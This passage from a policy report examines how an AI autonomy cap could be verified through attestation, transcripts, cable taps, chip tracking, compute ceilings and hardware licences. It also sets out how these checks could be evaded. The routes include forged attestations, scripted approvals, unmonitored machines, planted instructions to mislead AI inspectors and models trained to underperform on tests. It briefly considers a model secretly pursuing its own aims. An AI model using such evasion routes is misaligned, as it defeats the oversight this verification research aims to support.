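2. When the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it, from the first start-up program to the operating system, the scaffold, the settings file and the model's weights. Engineers call the result a measurement.
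3. The verifier sends the machine a random number.
4. The chip signs the measurement together with this number, so the owner cannot reply with a statement saved from last week.
5. The verifier uses the certificate to check that a genuine chip made the signature, and compares the measurement with the approved list.

If the firm has edited the approval list, the settings file's fingerprint changes and the measurement no longer matches. The verifier detects the mismatch without seeing the mailbox, the ledger or the model. Harack and colleagues point out that the verifier also does not need to know where the machine is, which could matter to an army.

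The measurement describes the machine at start-up, so it would not show that a program was altered in memory later. Designers therefore also have to prevent new code from loading while the machine runs. Many use a secure enclave, a walled-off part of a processor whose contents the machine's own administrators cannot read or change. Nvidia's recent AI chips have a similar feature, confidential computing, which would let a prover and a verifier inspect the code that will run while each hides its data from the other.

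An attestation covers only the machine that made it, so a firm could run the approved configuration on one server and an edited copy on another.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a large public service with attestation, announced in 2024. When an iPhone needs a bigger model than it can run, it sends the request to the service's servers. Apple promised to publish the measurement of every version of the server software in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurement appears in the log can read it. If Apple installed software that copied people's requests, phones would send nothing to those servers unless Apple added the software to the log, where researchers could find it.

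After start-up, Apple's servers run only code that Apple has signed, and they have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose log. Before sealing a server, Apple takes high-resolution images of its components, and an outside observer monitors further checks when it reaches the data centre. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* later introduced a security guide and tools that let outsiders examine the system. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a version to publish the software, so until then a phone may rely on a version that no outsider has examined. Apple could not later deny having used that version.

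The scheme gives a phone's owner good evidence that the server runs a software version on Apple's approved list. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) praises the design for ensuring that only legitimate code runs, but judges the guarantees to users limited because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple also makes the chips, operates the servers and writes the list. Two rival governments using such a scheme would have to split those jobs between them or give some to a third party.

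Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers delete each request after answering it so that Apple cannot spy on users, but an auditor checking a cap on AI autonomy would then have no transcript to examine. The deletion also prevents an agent from running inside one of these servers for 24 hours, because nothing carries over from one request to the next. A program on another computer could still send a request every few seconds for a month, and each would look like a new one.

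The phone enforces the rule from the other end of the connection by withholding data from unlisted servers, and this feature would transfer well. Banks could similarly accept automated payment orders only from attested scaffolds. An agent that logged in with a clerk's password would still get through, so banks would also need a way to tell a clerk from a program.

### When the machine's owner is the suspect

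Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial secure enclaves. A company that rents servers may accept that risk, because a cloud provider caught taking its own machines apart to spy on customers would lose their business. Under a treaty, the party being inspected owns the machines, and its best engineers can work on them in private for months. If they extract the secret key from one chip, they can sign a false statement that the approved configuration is running, and the verifier will see a genuine signature. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design confidential computing in its Hopper generation of chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

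The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer. If China attested with keys that an American company put into the chips, Washington might be able to obtain copies. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, Cankaya (2026) doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or even their own. Inspecting the chips would not settle the matter, because researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical impurities in its silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

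Rivals can't rely much on each other's attestations unless someone also watches the machine. Cankaya assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards will do this for as long as the system operates. A regulator checking companies in its own country can rely on attestation more, because a firm that broke open its own chips would risk prosecution, and its engineers might report it.

### Declaring the plan and keeping the transcript

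Attestation shows which software was loaded, and Harack and colleagues propose adding records of what the software did. Before deployment, the prover would submit an inference plan, which could contain the model's fingerprint, the identity of the chips, the permitted topics, limits on computation and text, and rules for different groups of users. For each exchange, the prover would keep an inference transcript with at least the model's fingerprint, the input and the output. A proof of inference would then show that the model produced that output from that input. An attestation signature is a quick form of proof. More robust methods exist, but they are still too slow for large-scale use.

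A plan could convert the 24-hour limit into a limit on tokens. If the agent's model writes 50 tokens a second, it produces at most 4.3 million tokens in 24 hours, and the plan could make that the maximum for one run. If the firm later moves the agent to chips that write 200 tokens a second, the agent reaches the maximum after six hours. A token limit therefore keeps the amount of work steadier than a time limit does, although a better model will still get more done with each token.

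The verifier could check the plan against the rules before the agent starts, run tests alongside it, or examine the transcripts afterwards. Later checks can be much more thorough. For example, a verifier could run a full copy of the model with the same random starting number and see whether it reproduces the output exactly. But an army may not want anyone to examine recent transcripts. Harack and colleagues suggest agreeing on a delay, but as with Altmann's delay for recordings of attacks, a violation could go on for months before anyone found it.

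Programs would do most of the checking, because people can't be made to forget what they have read. But when a program finds something ambiguous, the parties might want a person's judgement. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments inspect their source code in closely controlled facilities. An assessor might read a suspicious transcript under similar conditions, tell both governments only whether it complied, and then accept a ban on working for any state or major AI company for several years. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live and work in isolated locations for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most situations.

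The items they suggest for an inference plan do not include a person's approval. The plan covers the model's inputs and outputs, but the accounts agent's approval step comes later, when the scaffold determines what happens to the model's text. To express the test rule, the plan would have to include the scaffold, and the transcript would have to include the approvals.

### Recording the traffic in the cables

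Cankaya's draft proposes a system that does not rely on the AI chips' own reports. Cankaya argues that aggregate figures, such as a training run's total FLOP or the split between training and inference, give too little information about compliance to expose secret development or use. For instance, the accounts agent's figures would be the same with or without a clerk's approval. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every pass through a model.

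The evidence would come from taps on the data centre's cables, which Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposed for all the data that enters or leaves. The draft system works as follows:

1. Inspectors and the owner divide the data centre into closed units, perhaps of a few hundred chips each, that can communicate with the outside only through a tapped cable.
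2. The tap, a simple device that nobody can reprogram, computes fingerprints of the passing data and sends only these to the verifier. The owner receives the same fingerprints and recomputes them, to make sure that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
3. The owner keeps the data, along with a list of the tasks to which each fingerprint belongs.
4. Later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random, and the owner has to feed the matching data into a small group of isolated computers inside the data centre.
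5. These computers check the data against the fingerprints, rerun the computation to see whether it gives the recorded output, and test whether the model and its use comply with the rules.
6. At least three computers do this work separately. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. A verdict leaves the room only if they all agree.

Both sides need to trust only a few simple parts that contain no computing logic, not each other's chips. One example is the fibre splitter, which copies a light signal and is little more than fused glass. Guards and inspectors still have to make sure nobody reroutes a cable. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. In principle, engineers could build it from existing parts, but it is still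 only a design, with many open problems.

Rerunning a computation exactly is difficult because chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The owner would therefore record details that affect the order, such as how many requests a chip handled together. Cankaya has used this method to reproduce results exactly for Qwen3 4B, a small open model. When Cankaya posted *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* on a forum, one commenter objected that exact replay would force companies to freeze all their software and would slow most work down. The commenter later accepted that it is feasible for inference but still thought it would be much harder for training.

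Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. An accounts agent that pays bills without a clerk is one example. A computer can check whether a model is on a list, but someone has to judge whether its use was allowed. In the draft, Cankaya proposes giving that job to AI inspectors in the isolated room, and cites a prototype that reveals very little because it returns only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error" after reading private files. Cankaya also warns that a cheat could plant instructions in the records to mislead the inspector.

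### How many violations an audit would catch

Suppose the verifier audits a random share *p* of all records and *n* records show violations. The chance of picking at least one of those is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the verifier audits one record in a thousand and there are 3,000 violating records, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. With 100 violating records, it is less than 10 percent. A firm that added 100 every day would reach 3,000 in a month, so audits are much better at exposing repeated violations than a single breach.

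The formula holds only if auditors recognise every violation they pick. If they recognise only a share *r*, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − p × r)ⁿ.

| Share of violations that auditors recognise | Chance of catching at least one in 3,000 | Chance of catching at least one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 9.5% |
| Half | 78% | 4.9% |
| One in ten | 26% | 1.0% |
| One in a hundred | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| None, or the machines have no taps | 0% | 0% |

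A machine without a tap produces no fingerprints, so the verifier cannot pick its records and *p* is zero. If the firm moved two thirds of its 3,000 violating records to such machines, the chance of catching at least one of the remaining 1,000 would be 63 percent even with perfect auditors. If it moved all 3,000, auditing would find none of them.

The table may also be too optimistic, because it treats every record as an independent chance of detection. A disguise that fools the inspecting software once will probably fool it 3,000 times. Cankaya proposes keeping the records and examining them again with better software, so that a cheat would have to anticipate every future improvement. That helps only for as long as the owner has to store the data.

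The draft instead starts from the number of records the verifier checks, as the earlier calculation for recordings of attacks did. If one record in a thousand is bad, checking 3,000 records gives a 95 percent chance of finding a violation, however large the data centre is. Audits can therefore be small, but they can still miss many violations in a large fleet. In the draft's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, and one in a thousand of those is 17 million. If an unapproved agent run takes 100 requests, a clean audit of 3,000 records would not rule out up to 170,000 such runs every day.

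To have a 95 percent chance of catching 3,000 violating records in that fleet, the verifier would have to audit about 17 million requests a day. Rerunning them would occupy roughly 200 chips, a small fraction of the fleet, if replay is as fast as the original work. Cankaya hopes eventually to replace the isolated room with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the owner prove that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. With the system the draft cites, one chip needs 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving 17 million requests a day would take about 157,000 chips, most of the fleet.

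### Deterrence and false alarms

Cankaya argues that an audit doesn't have to catch every violation to deter cheating. A government that cheats on an agreement it has signed usually wants to do so in secret, so it should hold back if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure is larger than the expected gain. If that loss would be ten times the gain, a detection chance above 10 percent is enough. By this standard, auditors who recognise one violation in ten would still deter a government that planned 3,000.

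The argument works only if an alarm reliably means cheating. A fingerprint may fail to match because of a chip fault, and an AI inspector will sometimes misjudge an innocent record. If the inspector were wrong about one innocent record in 10,000, it would raise 1,700 false alarms in 17 million audits a day, while a random sample would include on average three of the 3,000 real violations. The verifier would have to investigate every alarm with equal suspicion or start ignoring them. Cankaya acknowledges the danger and wants the parties to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance how to investigate an alarm. Several readers on the forum were not satisfied. One pointed out that a cheat could hide among the false alarms instead of avoiding the auditors, and let the verifier get used to dismissing alarms.

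Rules that a program can check exactly, such as "every payment order has a valid signature from an authorised clerk", would produce far fewer false alarms. But the parties care about whether the clerk was really in charge, which a program can't check exactly. Making an autonomy cap easier to audit therefore means moving its wording away from what the parties care about.

### What happens outside the data centre

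Even a perfect audit of the data centre would cover only what happens up to the model's reply. The accounts agent's loop may run on an ordinary computer in the firm's office, which would receive the reply naming a payment and send the order to the bank. In that case, the audit would not show whether the computer asked a clerk for approval first or skipped that step.

The agent's next request would probably include a record of what happened, such as a clerk approving the payment at 14:03. An auditor could look for such records in the transcript, but the firm could change its scaffold to write them even when nobody had approved anything, and the resulting transcript would be identical to a genuine one.

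Signatures would make the approval harder to fake. Each clerk could have a card with a secret key, and the data centre could refuse any request from an agent that lacked a permit signed by a clerk within the last 24 hours. An auditor could then confirm from the transcripts that every request had a valid permit, however often the firm restarted the agent. This would deal with run length better than any rule about what counts as a new run. It would also require a permit for harmless overnight jobs, such as translating a catalogue, and an office might respond by leaving one card in a reader and letting a script sign everything. Human control of weapons is weakened when people approve by reflex, and in this case no person would be approving the requests at all.

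Firms have ordinary reasons to do this. An agent that asked for approval every 20 seconds would interrupt its user 1,440 times in an eight-hour day, and most people would look for a way to approve requests in bulk. The test rule reduces the problem by requiring approval for only a few kinds of action, but a business that pays hundreds of invoices a day would still feel pressure to approve them in bulk.

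Attesting the office computer would close some of these gaps, because a verifier could check that it runs an approved scaffold with the approval step in place. But the agreement would then cover a huge number of ordinary computers instead of a limited number of data centres. A treaty might reasonably require attestation at banks and weapons laboratories, but not in every office.

A cheat could still smuggle signals out of a closed unit inside the data centre through radio waves or power lines. Cankaya thinks it more realistic to reduce such leaks to less than a few thousand bits per second than to eliminate them. A thousand bits per second could carry about 125 characters of plain text a second, which is too little to steal a large model quickly but more than enough to send an agent's payment orders.

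The model may also be the one cheating. A commenter on the forum noted that Cankaya's two adversaries are both groups of people, and asked about an honest owner whose model pursues its own aims. The fingerprints would match and the replay would succeed, because the model did produce that text. Deterrence might also fail, since a model may have no reason to care about the consequences of exposure.

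### Machines that nobody declared

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Attestation, transcripts and taps mostly address declared uses. Cankaya treats hidden data centres as a separate political problem. If monitoring slows work down or raises its cost, companies have a reason to move even innocent work to unmonitored machines, which would make secretly run AI agents harder to find there.

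Baker and colleagues study only uses of thousands of chips over several months, which is far more computing than a single capped agent may need. They expect that the methods based on chips, taps and sensors can probably be circumvented until engineers have done much more research and testing.

Baker and colleagues also include methods that rely on people: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. These are relatively ready to use, and they may suit a cap on AI autonomy better than they suit most other rules. Staff can know that human approvals are being faked even when the transcripts don't show it, for example because an engineer wrote a script to sign them or a clerk left an approval card in the reader for months. But the number of accomplices can be very small, and Baker and colleagues warn that whistleblowing depends on how many there are and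 how loyal they remain.

### How the deployment checks score

These ratings apply each check to the test rule. They assume rival states, except in the last row.

| Check | Missed violations | Excess restriction | Drift | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested configuration | Many: other machines, forged attestations, scripted approvals | Moderate: general tools and quick updates | Moderate: the same scaffold does more with each new model | Minutes on another machine |
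| Inference plans and transcripts | Many: the scaffold and the approval lie outside them | Low | Moderate for token limits | Minutes |
| Taps with random audits | Few for unapproved models on monitored chips, many for approved models used without approval | Low, apart from the cost of exact replay | Low if auditors can update their software | Minutes on unmonitored chips |
| Attested configuration plus signed permits, within one country | Some: mainly scripted approvals and undeclared machines | High if every automated job needs a permit | Moderate | Minutes, but with legal risk |

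The breakout times are short because a firm only has to copy a scaffold to an unmonitored computer. The checks can make this harder if that computer has no model to connect to. A loop on a laptop still needs a capable model, and the largest models run only on expensive chips, so governments that controlled those chips could refuse service to any loop without a valid permit. They could not do this for smaller open models that run on a personal computer.

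## What can AI chips and data centres report or restrict?

Governments can refuse computing power to unapproved agents only if they know where the chips are and can restrict their use. Chips are a more promising target for this than software. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes Sastry and colleagues, who call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and add that very few companies produce it. A scaffold has none of these advantages because it is a handful of files that anyone can copy.

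The proposals range from location software that Nvidia's customers already run to sealed processors that exist mainly as designs. Those closest to wide use reveal the least about how an agent behaves.

### Counting chips and finding them

A verifier could start with a register of every advanced chip and its owner. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining such a register with checks on where the chips are. The register alone would soon be wrong, because smugglers resell chips. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Juniewicz's *Trade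 data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds that the gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The most promising location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in key and sends it back, and the landmark times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,000 km and the chip is within 500 km. A reply from Shenzhen to a landmark in Singapore, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds, so a faster reply would rule out Shenzhen. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer.

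IAPS judged that engineers could do this in software, fairly cheaply. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares timed signals with alternatives such as video inspections and inventory software. It favours timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, and recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks. It also warns that timed signals have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

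If a chip stops responding to location checks, it may have been smuggled to Shenzhen, but it may also be broken or in a warehouse, so someone has to go and check. If 1% of chips stopped responding each year, a register of a million chips would produce 10,000 cases to investigate. A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could also use a computer near the landmark to answer in the chip's place while the chip ran elsewhere.

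A chip's location also reveals little about how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. Location tracking therefore cannot check the test rule, because even the exact address of the chips that run the accounts agent would not reveal whether a clerk approves its payments. Counting chips still helps indirectly, because taps and transcripts cover only the machines that inspectors know about.

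### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced location software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Each of its data-centre chips leaves the factory with a digital certificate. The software collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with the certificate and sends them to Nvidia's servers for checking, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that the software was voluntary at first, that customers installed it themselves, and that Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data.

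On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would begin requiring the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia put the software's coverage at more than 100,000 chips, which is a sizeable field trial but well below the estimated number of smuggled chips. Smugglers are also the customers least likely to install it. Two weeks before the announcement, the company had refused to clarify whether the tool could find smuggled chips, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026).

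The announcement came as Congress was preparing to make tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the original bill would require exported AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms", which might include export certificates and regular check-ins with a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The draft under discussion in November 2026 let companies comply through inspections, their own attestations or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

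In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in saying this, but Nvidia's own deployment makes his claim easy to believe.

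A bill in the US Congress would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose consent the sponsors needed agreed on 3 December to attach the bill to the annual defence act. It is not yet law, though Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

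Some Chinese companies rent chips in other countries' data centres instead of buying them, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. Location checks would not catch this because the chips never move. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate these rentals. As the news reports describe them, all these measures concern who uses the chips and where, and none restricts what an AI system may do without a person.

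### A ceiling on the number of agents

A meter that counts a chip's operations would measure agents' activity more directly. The meter could be inside the chip or in a separate device, and could report a total without disclosing the text that the model read or wrote. Governments could then limit how fast a data centre or a country may compute. Aguirre proposed a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for any one system.

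To see what this ceiling would mean for agents, start with the work behind one token. A model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight that it uses. Engineers also call weights parameters, and many large models use only some of theirs for any given token, so the number that counts is the active parameters. The ceiling on agents is therefore:

agents = limit in FLOP per second ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

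For a model with a trillion active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second, this gives

10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^12 × 50) = 10^20 ÷ 10^14 = 1,000,000 agents

For a model with 50 billion active parameters, it gives

10^20 ÷ (2 × 5 × 10^10 × 50) = 10^20 ÷ (5 × 10^12) = 20,000,000 agents

| Ceiling | Roughly how many H100 chips | Agents, trillion-parameter model | Agents, 50-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
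| 10^20 FLOP per second | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| 10^17 FLOP per second | 100 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP per second | 1 | 10 | 200 |

These figures assume chips running at full speed. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and agents also use computation to read, so the real figures are lower. But an agent waiting for a web page or a test result uses almost no computation, so a data centre could host far more agents than are writing at any one moment. The bottom row is also theoretical for the larger model, because its weights would fill the memory of at least a dozen H100s.

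A ceiling like this could keep a company from running a hundred million agents at once, and it gives a verifier some evidence about supervision. If a company may run up to a million agents and has 2,000 people to approve their actions, each person may have to watch 500, and a government might reasonably doubt that they watch carefully. But no ceiling in the table shows whether any single agent acts without supervision. The accounts agent uses 10^14 FLOP per second, one millionth of the largest ceiling, whether or not a clerk supervises it. To rule out an unsupervised agent this way, a government would have to set the ceiling so low that the model could not run at all.

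The meter can't enforce the 24-hour clause either, because two agents that each work for 12 hours use as much computation as one that works for 24.

The limit would also permit more agents as models became more efficient. If a model with 50 billion active parameters could do what a trillion-parameter model does today, the same limit would permit twenty times as many agents of that ability.

### Licences that run out

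A licence can stop a chip from being used, while a meter only reports its use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version in which a small processor on the AI chip holds a digital certificate that a regulator has to renew. If the certificate expires, the chip slows down or stops. ynet reports that Foster plans to introduce a bill in early 2027 that would prevent chips from running at all without a valid licence. Timed signals only alert people after someone has moved a chip, whereas a licence could make a stolen chip useless.

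A government that decides to ignore an agreement the day after it renews a 90-day licence has almost three months of unrestricted use. Shorter licences reduce this breakout time, but a fault in the regulator's servers could then shut down computers in hospitals and banks within days.

A licence applies to a chip, and one chip may serve many agents, so a regulator that required a person to renew the licence every day could not enforce the 24-hour limit on each agent separately. At the speeds in the example, a rack of 72 chips could run 720 agents. One signature a day would cover all 720, and a refusal would stop all of them, including those doing nothing wrong.

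Licences are much better suited to another clause of the test rule, which forbids an AI system to start a training run without a person's approval. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes schemes in which a large run can begin only after every required party has signed it cryptographically. Two governments and a company could each hold a key. Requiring signatures is practical for large runs because they are rare, need thousands of chips and have a definite beginning. Small runs would still escape the requirement. The six-day training that turned Qwen3-32B into a better software agent used 64 chips, and requiring signatures for runs of that size would cover a lot of ordinary engineering. Signatures also prove only that the keys were used, and an agent might have access to one.

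### Slow links between groups of chips

Regulators could instead limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. Training spreads the work over thousands of chips, which must combine their corrections to the weights after every step. If a model has a trillion weights and each correction takes two bytes, every group must send two terabytes per step. Over a link of one gigabit per second, that takes about four and a half hours, so the transfers for a run of 100,000 steps would take about fifty years.

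Inference needs much less communication between groups of chips than training does. A group large enough to hold the model can answer a request alone and sends out only text. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 200 bytes a second, so the same slow link could carry the output of about 600,000 agents. A limit on links would therefore hinder large training runs while letting hospitals and offices keep using models. This makes it poorly suited to an autonomy cap, because agents also run on inference.

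The limit may not hold back training for long, either. If engineers could compress the corrections a hundredfold and exchange them every hundred steps, the fifty years of waiting would shrink to less than two days. The model's quality might suffer somewhat, but Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that developers can spread training over many data centres with little loss. The United States has already tried a mild form of the restriction. Its 2022 export rules covered chips with fast links, and Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on about 2,000 H800s.

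### A sealed processor beside the chip

The most ambitious design combines these functions in one device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices called flexHEGs, each of which holds an AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the study, which began with a concept by the mathematician David Dalrymple.

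All data and instructions to and from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt them, sign statements about them and block work that breaks a rule. Processors in different enclosures would combine their records, so a data centre could prove it trained a model with less than a stated amount of computation without revealing the exact figure. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the secrets inside, including the signing key. It could also burn out microscopic fuses and destroy the chip.

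The rules would be software, set by the owner or jointly by a group of states, depending on the agreement. The guarantee processor would have to install an update every three months, for example, or block the chip. This would keep security fixes current and let the parties change the rules as models change, which a fixed limit such as the ABM Treaty's three million watt-square-metres did not allow. Updates could lower a training ceiling as methods improved, although the parties would have to agree on each reduction.

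Petrie and colleagues focus mostly on large training runs and dangerous models. States could promise to limit training runs to a certain size, and the devices could show that no larger run had taken place on a given set of chips. A device might also refuse to continue training once a model showed dangerous abilities in a test. They admit this last idea has a serious weakness, since a developer could train a model to do badly on the test.

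One of their proposals, controlled deployment, comes close to an autonomy cap. The devices encrypt a model so that only approved devices can run it, and only with certain safeguards in place. The parties could presumably make the signed daily permit from the previous section one of those safeguards. A guarantee processor would then run the accounts agent's model only for requests with a permit. The firm could not avoid this check by editing its scaffold or by copying the agent to an unapproved server, where the weights would be unreadable. This is the main advantage over an attested configuration, and it would matter a great deal for large models whose weights had never left such devices.

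It would still not show who was holding the clerk's card, or what the office computer did with the model's reply. In weapons, a guarantee processor could certify how a drone's software was set up, but Petrie and colleagues consider it very hard to ensure that nobody swaps the processor out when a war begins.

These devices are unlikely to be available soon. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. The enclosure would have to withstand the kind of physical attack that has defeated commercial secure enclaves.

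### Checking a declared training run

Even without special chips, a verifier could test whether a declared training run took place as described. The method combines several checks that Baker and colleagues discuss:

1. Before the run, the developer declares the code, the data, the number of chips and the expected computation, and hands over fingerprints of the code and data.
2. During the run, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and hands over the fingerprint of each copy.
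3. Power meters and network taps record how hard the chips work and how much they exchange.
4. After the run, the verifier picks some intervals at random. A small cluster that both sides trust starts from the saved weights, repeats the training with the declared data, and checks whether it arrives at the next saved copy.
5. The verifier adds up all declared work and compares the sum with what the chips could have done in that time.

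Suppose the developer saved a thousand copies and the verifier repeats twenty intervals, which takes two percent of the original run's compute. If the developer misreported a tenth of the intervals, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. If the developer misreported only one interval in a hundred, the chance is 18 percent.

Repeating samples shows that the declared run is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. The last step, compute accounting, checks for other work. Ten thousand chips at 10^15 FLOP per second can perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, and no real run comes near that. Suppose a firm declares a run of 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP and reports that its chips averaged 35 percent of their top speed. The run would then account for the whole month. But if the chips actually averaged 40 percent, the run took only seven eighths of the month, and the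 chips could have performed another 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in the remaining days.

That is more than the MIRI draft's limit for an entire training run. Used for inference instead, it would keep 5,000 agents with trillion-parameter models running continuously for the month. A power meter would not reveal the false report, because the chips would be busy throughout. Baker and colleagues therefore list, among the open problems, how to estimate the fastest speed at which a given program could run on given machines. They also want tests that detect code and data designed to pass a check that reruns only part of the work.

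The checks would work better for a restriction on training than for one on running models. An inspector who reruns samples of a training run learns which code and data were used, and therefore whether the model practised long tasks with tools. That could support a ban on such training, though the ban's effects would be limited. The training record doesn't show whether a model is later run as an unsupervised agent.

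### Six layers of evidence

Each of these methods has gaps, so Baker and colleagues propose building several at once. Their working paper, based on the literature and 18 expert interviews, identifies six largely independent layers. In principle, any one of them could verify compliance alone if fully developed. The last column of the table below applies each layer to the test rule.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | What it could reveal about the test rule |
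|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chip records its own work for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing | Which model ran and when |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the traffic between chips and compare it with declared uses | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip | The same, less directly |
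| Analog sensors | Readings such as power use give a total that the declared work must match, and trusted computers repeat samples | Needs separate trusted clusters and much more research | How much computing is unexplained |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Few or loyal accomplices | Faked approvals |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Accomplices may lie well | Faked approvals |
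| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check | Hidden data centres |

If each of the six layers independently missed half of all violations, together they would miss only one in 64. The combination is less effective for an autonomy cap, because the first three layers all monitor the chips and cannot detect whether a clerk approved the accounts agent's payment. On the same assumption, the other three layers, which rely on people, would miss one in eight of these violations.

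Baker and colleagues also point out that checking a technical rule is a separate task from finding one that achieves the policy's aim. Even if inspectors confirmed beyond doubt that a data centre stayed below 10^20 FLOP per second, governments would still have to ask whether that number was relevant to their concern. If the concern is unsupervised agents, the number has very little relevance.

### Inside the chip or outside it?

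Specialists disagree about where to put the monitoring. Features inside the chip offer the clearest view of what it does, and Baker and colleagues think they could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But the verifier must trust whoever designed and made the chip. External devices reveal less, though engineers can design them purely for security and attach some of them to existing chips. Baker and colleagues count flexHEGs as external devices because the guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip. But the two share a sealed enclosure, so flexHEGs, like on-chip features, need new manufacturing.

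Fear of hidden functions makes the choice harder. A backdoor lets a device's maker or a spy agency get into it without the owner's knowledge. In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to the news site Vietnam Star.

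Nvidia has a commercial interest in the argument, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can switch off, but it is still a good argument against secret controls. The designs above, however, would be public, and Petrie and colleagues want everything in the device to be open source. They also keep the circuit that destroys the chip separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the circuit remotely.

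Publishing a chip's design and code is not enough, however. Inspectors could scan a finished chip and compare it with the published design, but Baker and colleagues list how to do this as an open research problem, and Cankaya noted that a saboteur can alter a chip in ways that are hard to see even with an electron microscope. An expiring licence is also a kill switch by design, even if its code is public. If one government issues the renewals, it can shut down another country's computers by not renewing their licences.

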